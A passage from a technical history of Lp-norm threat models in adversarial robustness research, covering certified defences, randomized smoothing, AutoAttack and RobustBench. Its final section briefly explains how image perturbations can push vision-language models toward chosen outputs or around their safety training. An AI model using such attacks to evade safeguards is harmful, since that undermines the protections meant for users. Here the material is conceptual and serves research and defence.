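Schott and colleagues concluded that the defence "overfits" the L-infinity norm and does little better than rounding every pixel. The median distance was 0.34 for both, which supports the second claim. At ε = 0.3, however, adversarial training gave 88% accuracy and rounding only 64%, so adversarial training did more for the digits that were easiest to attack.

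Schott and colleagues' own method, analysis by synthesis, learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. No single classifier did best in all three norms. The version without rounding had the best L2 result but only 8% accuracy under L-infinity attacks at ε = 0.3. The version with rounding did best in L-infinity and L0, but its L2 distance was no better than that of Mądry and colleagues' classifier. Schott and colleagues also warned that their models are hard to attack with gradients, which might give them an unfair advantage. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered images.

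### Proving that no perturbation works

PGD finds only some of the harmful perturbations in the set, so a better attack could still lower the 89.3% accuracy of the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. Ruling out all harmful perturbations requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the set contains none.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018; first released in 2017) calculate robustness certificates for ReLU networks. They start with the range of values each pixel can take and work out the resulting range for each unit in the network. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, no attack in the L-infinity ball can succeed.

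A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Let the image be (0.6, 0.4), with ε = 0.1, so that the first pixel can lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The inputs to the hidden units are

a = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and b = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1

Each unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the correct class leads the other class by ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). For the original image, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, so the lead is 0.4.

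An L-infinity attacker can change each of a and b by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which is 0.2 in both cases. So a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Since a is always positive, its ReLU has no effect. The range of b includes zero, where its ReLU has a kink, and such kinks make the problem hard to solve exactly in a large network.

Wong and Kolter enclose the kinked graph in a triangle. Its upper side is the straight line between the two ends of the graph, so ReLU(b) is never more than 0.75b + 0.075. Substituting this line gives a linear lower bound on the lead:

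ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) ≥ a − 0.75b − 0.075 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5

For the original image, this bound is 0.35. The attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 × (0.25 + 1.75) = 0.2, so the lead is certified to be at least 0.15 everywhere in the ball. The true minimum is 0.2, so the triangle makes the certified bound slightly loose.

A cruder method would subtract the highest value of b from the lowest value of a, which gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and proves nothing. Those two values can't occur together, because one requires the darkest permitted x₁ and the other the brightest. The linear bound avoids this mistake because it still depends on the pixels.

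In a deeper network, the same calculation gives lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer from the second layer to the final scores. Finding the best bound is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, but solving one for every image and every wrong class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use its dual, a related problem for which any valid solution gives a correct bound, though not necessarily the best one. They show that once the limits on the hidden units are known, one such solution can be computed with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. They can therefore train a network so that its certificates are stronger.

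### What the certificates cover

Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and compared it with an ordinary one. The figures are error rates.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Proven limit for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| With certificates | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

No L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 can raise the second network's error on the test set above 5.82%. Images without a certificate aren't necessarily vulnerable, and the error under PGD was only 4.11%. Mądry and colleagues used a budget three times as large, so their 89.3% accuracy, also on MNIST under L-infinity attacks, can't be compared directly with this result.

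On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, the certified network had a proven error limit of 34.53%. It misclassified 21.73% of unaltered images, compared with 9.36% for an ordinary network. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, which made the method impractical for ImageNet.

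The method also works with norms other than L-infinity. In the example, the attacker's 0.2 is ε times the L1 norm of the coefficients, and L1 appears only because it is the dual of L-infinity. Wong and Kolter note that for any other convex Lp ball, one can use the corresponding dual norm instead. This excludes L0, whose ball isn't convex. They ran all their experiments with L-infinity, which they thought gave a compelling picture of images that look identical. They added that future work would have to go beyond simple norm bounds, and mentioned attacks with printed glasses, rotations and translations.

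Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. For a linear approximation of the network, an L-infinity attacker gains ε times the L1 norm of the gradient at the original image. They replaced that norm with the largest L1 norm the gradient has anywhere in the ball, which gives a valid limit on the attacker's gain even when the network is far from linear. They could not compute this maximum exactly, so they bounded it with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix.

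Their method covered only networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, it proved that no attack could cause more than 35% error, while PGD caused about 15%. They also exchanged networks of this size with Wong and Kolter to compare the two certificates.

| Network | PGD error | Limit from the semidefinite program | Limit from the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the semidefinite program | 15% | 35% | 99% |
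| Trained for the linear program | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate was useful only for the network trained with it. An upper bound of 99% on the error of a network that PGD fools 15% of the time reflects a weak proof rather than a weak network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang later developed a tighter method for ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

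In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues describe L-infinity as a "commonly-used proxy" for imperceptible changes, which they consider hard to define. They chose it because nobody yet knew how to build accurate classifiers that were robust even under this proxy. They also call the L-infinity limit "the standard constraint first proposed in Szegedy et al.," although Szegedy and colleagues had minimized the L2 length. By January 2018, the L-infinity ball was so familiar that even careful researchers could misattribute it.

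## 2018 to 2026: Benchmarks, objections and present use

By 2018, researchers proposing a defence could take a norm, a budget and an attack from earlier papers without explaining any of them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that followed what they called the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the dataset, may add a perturbation whose Lp norm is at most ε, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. Goodfellow, who had made the first case for L-infinity in 2014, was a co-author.

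### Looking for an attacker who obeys the rules

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers work under such a limit. They grouped attackers by the inputs each is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each group.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None that they found convincing |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
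| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that security guards won't notice |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

The norm ball comes closest to the first row. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so pirates have no reason to keep their changes small. Papers on defences often mentioned a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars, but a vandal can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues also rejected L0 limits on malware features, because malware authors can rewrite their programs as much as they like. They made an exception for an earlier spam study that gave a realistic reason for its L0 limit.

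They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary network, so an attacker would need about 8 tries on average instead of 21.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defence, the best at the time, without any limit on distance. They changed only background pixels more than two steps away from any bright pixel, which left the digit intact but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In another test, they drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, and the network made an error after a median of six tries. They pointed out that these changes were very large under every Lp norm. A ball big enough to include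 them would also include images of other digits, so raising ε can't make the norm ball a model of this attacker.

### Asking people what they see

The other objection of 2018 concerned perception. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) separated two assumptions behind using a norm to measure similarity. One is that images that look alike are close together in the norm. Rotated and shifted images were already known counterexamples. In two examples they reproduce, a slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 photograph differs from the original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values, and at least one value changes by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

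The converse assumption is that images close together look alike. Sharif and colleagues tested it in three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. (Their workshop abstract gives 299, but the three groups add up to 399.) Each participant labelled 25 images of a single kind, either unaltered, altered to fool a network, or altered to fool both a network and people. The studies used the two networks that Mądry and colleagues had published.

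For L0, the ordinary attack was the saliency-map attack, which changed an average of 4.9% of the pixels in an MNIST digit. To fool people as well, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's classification as they went. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest pair of different digits differed at 63 pixels, so hand edits can turn one digit into another with far fewer changes than the differences between real handwritten digits suggest.

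For L2 and L-infinity, Sharif and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs and gradient attacks. They steered the attacks with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look, up to a maximum of 1, by comparing local patterns of brightness and contrast. They favoured a high SSIM in attacks meant to fool only the network and a low one in attacks meant to fool people. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label.

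| Norm and limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. Sharif and colleagues compared two sets of digits with about the same number of changed pixels. People read nearly all of one set correctly but almost none of the other, which had been edited by hand, and the majority answer was wrong for every hand-edited digit. A model that resisted all L0 changes of this size would therefore have to keep classifying some images as a 3 after most people saw them as an 8.

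The other two results depend more on the limits chosen. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in the literature, so they chose 6, whereas the main public benchmark later settled on 0.5. Their L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the 8 that Mądry and colleagues had used. Even the attack that was supposed to be invisible lowered participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that people might not be fooled at lower limits. They showed that a small distance does not guarantee similarity, but not that a change of 8 levels can make people mistake a dog for a cat.

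### Why researchers kept the bounded problem

The usual defence was that the problem is worth solving even if attackers don't obey norm limits, and few researchers claimed that they do. Gilmer and colleagues' paper includes part of this defence, because Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on some points and the paper records his views separately. It explains that he, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and had hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

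By 2018, the best defenses against Lp-bounded attacks were trained directly on the Lp metric, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote that these defenses did not seem to help under other threat models. Goodfellow still thought this basic research might matter for security later.

He also disagreed about the test set attack. He thought accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack should be weighted by how often attackers will appear. For example, in the CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack by 42.3 points. It therefore raises overall accuracy if more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of inputs come from such an attacker. This calculation assumes that the attacker stays within 8 grey levels, which Gilmer and colleagues doubted.

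Others defended the problem because it was still unsolved, as Raghunathan and colleagues had when they chose L-infinity. In a related argument, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the most widely used ranking of defences, calls robustness to small Lp perturbations "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Carlini made a similar argument in 2022, defending small perturbations as the harder setting for an attacker.

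The minimum-requirement argument holds only if every image in the ball keeps its label, so it is sound for small budgets and fails at the L0 limit that Sharif and colleagues tested. A network that meets the requirement is also not necessarily better in other respects. In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of corruption.

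### Certificates from random noise

During this debate, researchers gained a new mathematical reason to use L2. The certification methods of 2017 and 2018 required too much computation to use on ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained L2 certificates at that scale by treating the network as a black box and adding noise to its input.

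Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the label that f gives most often. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this method for the first certified ImageNet classifier, and Li and colleagues had improved the guarantee, but both certified a smaller radius than the method provides.

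Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the most common label A under noise, and let p_B be an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

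Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier returns "dog" for at least 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph. All other labels together get at most 10%, so p_B is 0.1. The certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If "dog" came up 99% of the time, the radius would be 1.16. More noise would also increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but in practice the probability of "dog" falls because noisier images are harder to classify.

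The certificate is an L2 ball because the probability density of Gaussian noise depends only on the noise's Euclidean length. The cloud of noisy copies around an image is therefore equally dense in every direction. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the cloud by δ. The overlap between the shifted cloud and the original depends on the L2 length of δ, not on its direction or how it is spread over the pixels.

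Since nothing else is known about f, the proof must cover the worst base classifier that fits the measured probabilities. That classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In the example, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the photograph, or 0.64 in pixel units. If the attacker moves the photograph 0.3 towards the boundary, "dog" still gets 75% of the votes. It gets exactly half at 0.64 and loses the vote beyond that.

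Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot give a larger guarantee. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. The certifiable set is therefore exactly an L2 ball. A particular network may well withstand larger perturbations, but proving it would require more information about that network.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use random samples to estimate a lower bound on it. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty. The table shows their ImageNet results.

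| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise, σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii allow large changes to a few pixels but only tiny changes to all of them at once. A radius of 0.64 allows one colour value to change by 163 grey levels. If all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph are changed equally, it allows less than half a grey level each. The L2 radius would have to be about 6.1, twice the largest in the table, to include an L-infinity ball with a radius of 4 grey levels, a common budget for ImageNet.

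Cohen and colleagues certified robustness in L2 because they used Gaussian noise, not because they thought attackers were limited in L2. Lecuyer and colleagues had obtained L1 certificates with Laplace noise, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other sets of perturbations. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers later looked for such noise, but symmetric Gaussian noise, which certifies only L2 balls, remained the most common choice.

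### Training against several norms

A defender who doesn't know which norm an attacker will use might try to resist all of them. Schott and colleagues had already shown that the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resisted L-infinity attacks but failed against small L2 and L0 changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether this weakness was specific to one network or whether robustness to one norm conflicts with robustness to another.

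They first proved that a conflict can exist. In their artificial task, an input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the class label. Each weak feature is drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 or slightly below zero for class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum is informative.

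Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. For class +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct class about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with ε = 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the average of the sum to −200 and makes the sign wrong about 98% of the time. The same attacker can change the strong feature by only 0.04. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2.

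A classifier can therefore resist the L-infinity attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by relying on the weak ones, but not both. If the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1, the input could come from class +1 after an L-infinity attack or from class −1 after an L1 attack, and the classifier can't tell which. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. They found a similar conflict between L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, but cautioned that real images are far more complicated than this task.

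On real images the conflict was milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once, using either all the adversarial examples or only the most damaging one for each image. Their MNIST budgets were 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, and their CIFAR-10 budgets were 4 grey levels in L-infinity and a total of 2,000 grey levels in L1. They also tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The combined networks' error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained and tested on a single attack.

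Training against L1 needed a new attack. The best single step under an L1 limit changes only one coordinate, so ordinary PGD takes a very long time to spread a change over many pixels. This is a practical reason why L1 training had been less common than L2 or L-infinity training, where one step changes every pixel. Tramèr and Boneh's version of PGD changes a chosen fraction of the coordinates with the largest gradients at each step.

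Tramèr and Boneh's worst result came on MNIST with all three norms. The trained network seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks, but only because gradient attacks could not find its errors. When they added attacks that use no gradients, its accuracy was about 50%. It had probably learned the same kind of threshold on each pixel that Mądry and colleagues had found in their network. Other researchers had already built separate MNIST networks that resisted each kind of attack, but an ensemble of two such networks may resist neither kind.

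These results support testing against several norms, but they also give a developer who wants a high score a reason to train for only one.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Reported scores were also unreliable. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be weaker than claimed, usually because the original attacks were too weak. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, was a response to this problem. It is a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning, and each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

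1. PGD with step sizes that adjust automatically, raising the usual training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on the gaps between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this loss, so very large logits like those of distilled networks can't hide the gradient.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at specific wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and can therefore find errors that the other three miss.

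An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, regardless of the order in which the attacks run. The RobustBench documentation includes a small example with the first two attacks. A network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first attack caused it to misclassify 19 of these, and the second caused it to misclassify one more. That left 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images had given 58%.

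Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack and ran the tests themselves instead of relying on reported figures. They accept only networks that generally have non-zero gradients and that classify images without using randomness or running an optimization. Defences that break these rules often only make attacks harder to run. The rules also exclude randomized smoothing, although Croce and colleagues recognize that its guarantees are real.

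Even with these rules, a fixed set of attacks can miss errors. One network had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack. Square Attack had lowered the accuracy remaining after the three gradient-based attacks by more than 10%, which suggested that the score might still be too high. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, the accuracy fell to 7.4%. They therefore also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

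RobustBench ranks networks under L-infinity and L2, but not under L0 or L1. Croce and colleagues chose the two norms because they were "the most studied settings in the literature". They took the budgets from earlier papers, using 8 grey levels in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4 grey levels in L-infinity for ImageNet. They say these budgets are meant to leave the correct label unchanged. In 2020, its maintainers promised on the RobustBench website to add other kinds of perturbation. They have since added common corruptions such as fog and blur, but these are fixed distortions, with no attacker searching for the worst case.

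L-infinity was more popular than L2. In late 2020, the CIFAR-10 ranking had 46 entries for L-infinity and nine for L2. The network from Mądry and colleagues was listed with 44.0% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% they had measured with their strongest PGD attack in 2017.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. The highest in RobustBench's list of downloadable models, whose newest entries date from 2024, are 73.71% in L-infinity and 84.97% in L2. The full ranking contains a few more networks. Wu, Song and colleagues report higher scores from their own AutoAttack tests in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained large vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, mostly on synthetic images.

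| CIFAR-10 results | L-infinity, 8 grey levels | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, best in late 2020 | 65.87% | 80.53% |
| RobustBench, best downloadable model | 73.71% | 84.97% |
| Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 86.06% |

Wu and colleagues describe their L-infinity result as a 3.9-point improvement, but they compare it with an older leading model that scored 71.07%. The gain over the best downloadable model is about 1.3 points.

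The L2 scores are higher in every row, but the two budgets allow different changes, so the scores don't show that L2 attacks are easier to resist. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8 levels gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Within that budget, an attacker can shift every value by only 2.3 levels, but could instead change a single value by 127.

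A ranking like this gives researchers a reason to keep the same norm and budget. The leaderboard has no category for a network trained against changes of 10 grey levels or against L1 perturbations. The software also makes the standard norms easy to use, since a user selects the threat model by typing "Linf" or "L2" into one line of code. Croce and colleagues also note that researchers commonly test new L-infinity attacks on the networks published by Mądry and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Those networks helped to standardise the norm for attacks, as the leaderboard did for defences.

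### What happened to the alternatives

By 2018, researchers had other attacks to choose from. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, which produces large Lp distances but little visible difference. In a test, 93 online workers each saw an original and an altered photograph side by side for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

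*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes a similar test of two attacks that change an image's colours or textures without a norm limit. Workers saw each pair for three seconds and chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes. So attackers can make convincing changes that fall outside any reasonable norm ball.

A realistic attack does not by itself give researchers a threat model to replace the norm ball. The workers judged the particular images that each attack had produced, but researchers need a set with a definite boundary to certify a defence or compare two defences fairly. To measure robust accuracy, they must also be confident that the correct label is the same everywhere in that set. A norm ball meets both requirements if its radius is small enough. PGD also needs a fast way to return to the set after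 every step, which clipping provides for L-infinity.

Sharif and colleagues found that replacing the norm with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, does not solve the problem, because SSIM can be high for images of different people and low for images of the same thing. They swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and its SSIM with the original was 0.95. Adding a little random noise to the original gave a lower score of 0.87, although it still showed the same person. A horse that had only been rotated and shifted scored 0.36.

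Croce and colleagues describe the search for threat models closer to human perception as an active area of research. They defend work on Lp norms partly on the grounds that it is useful outside security, such as for adapting a trained network to a new task or explaining a network's decisions.

Another option is to keep the norms and add other attacks. MultiRobustBench uses nine to test CIFAR-10 networks. Three have L1, L2 and L-infinity limits, and the other six use elastic distortion, changes to JPEG-compressed data (in two versions), recolouring, moved pixels, or a distance computed from a network's internal activations. Each attack runs at 20 strengths, for 180 settings in total. MultiRobustBench ranks networks separately by average and worst-case performance, and a network can lead one ranking without leading the other. These results describe a network much better than a single percentage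 at 8 grey levels, but they take longer to produce and are harder to quote.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The usual norms have changed little. Wu and colleagues report L-infinity and L2 results at the RobustBench budgets and give no separate argument for either norm. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) write that attacks most often use p = 1, 2 or infinity, typically without systematic study of how p affects the perturbation. They set out to study other values as well, so the choice of p was still an open research question more than ten years after the first attacks on deep networks.

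RobustBench does not include L0, but work on it has picked up again. L0 attacks were hard to optimize because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. σ-zero, a recent L0 attack, replaces the count with a smooth approximation in which a pixel that changes by δ contributes δ²/(δ² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and an unchanged pixel counts as zero. Gradient descent can reduce the sum of these contributions, and the attack resets the smallest changes to zero as it runs.

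Verifying L0 robustness was hard for a different reason. Wong and Kolter's methods need a convex set, and an L0 ball is not convex. One solution is to prove robustness for the ball's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. If the attacker may change one pixel of a two-pixel, mid-grey image, the L0 ball is a cross and its hull is the diamond that joins the four tips. In general, each pixel's change can be measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, and the hull contains every valid image whose fractions add up to no more than the number of pixels the attacker may change.

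The diamond includes images in which both pixels have changed by half the maximum, which the L0 attacker can't produce. A proof for the hull is therefore stricter than necessary, and a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. For a linear score, though, the hull and the original L0 ball have the same worst case, because the largest possible gain lies at a corner of the hull and every corner belongs to the ball.

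Researchers can also combine minimum-norm attacks, as AutoAttack combines attacks at a fixed budget. If three attacks fool a network at L2 distances of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1 from the same image, they record the smallest distance, 0.6. Because minimum distances cover every budget, the result does not depend on a chosen budget such as 0.5 in L2 or 8 grey levels in L-infinity, though it still depends on the norm.

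### Images and text in language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, are open to the same kind of attack because the image is still a grid of pixel values. An attacker can run PGD in the same L-infinity ball and change only the loss, so that the attack raises the probability of a chosen sentence instead of lowering the probability of the correct label. The limit makes sense if the attacker is altering somebody else's picture and wants nobody to notice. A user who uploads his own picture to get around a model's safety training has no original to stay close to, so his case belongs in the last row of Gilmer and colleagues' table.

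Text has no measure that fits as easily. A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with an ID number. The numbers are only labels, so token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 9,000, and limiting the change in the number to ε would be meaningless. An attacker also cannot change a word by a hundredth of its value, so text has no direct equivalent of a slight change to every pixel in a photograph.

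Counting changed words, as the spam researchers did, is a poor measure of changes in meaning. Adding the single word "not" reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. For spam, the count at least served as a proxy for the damage to the sales pitch, but someone attacking a chatbot usually writes the whole prompt and can make it as long and strange as they like.

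Norms can be used with language models when they are applied to embeddings rather than to text. An embedding is a vector, learned in training, that the model substitutes for a token before processing it. A developer can draw an L2 ball around each embedding and train the model against the worst perturbation inside it. This takes much less compute than searching through possible prompts, because the attack can follow a gradient. Most points in such a ball don't correspond to any word, so the model trains against inputs that nobody could type. The ball may also leave out the prompts that real attackers use, since a rewritten request can be far from the original at every position. The radius is also harder to interpret than it is for images. A change of 8 grey levels means the same thing for every photograph, but the scale of embeddings differs between models, so a radius that is small for one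 model may reach neighbouring words in another.
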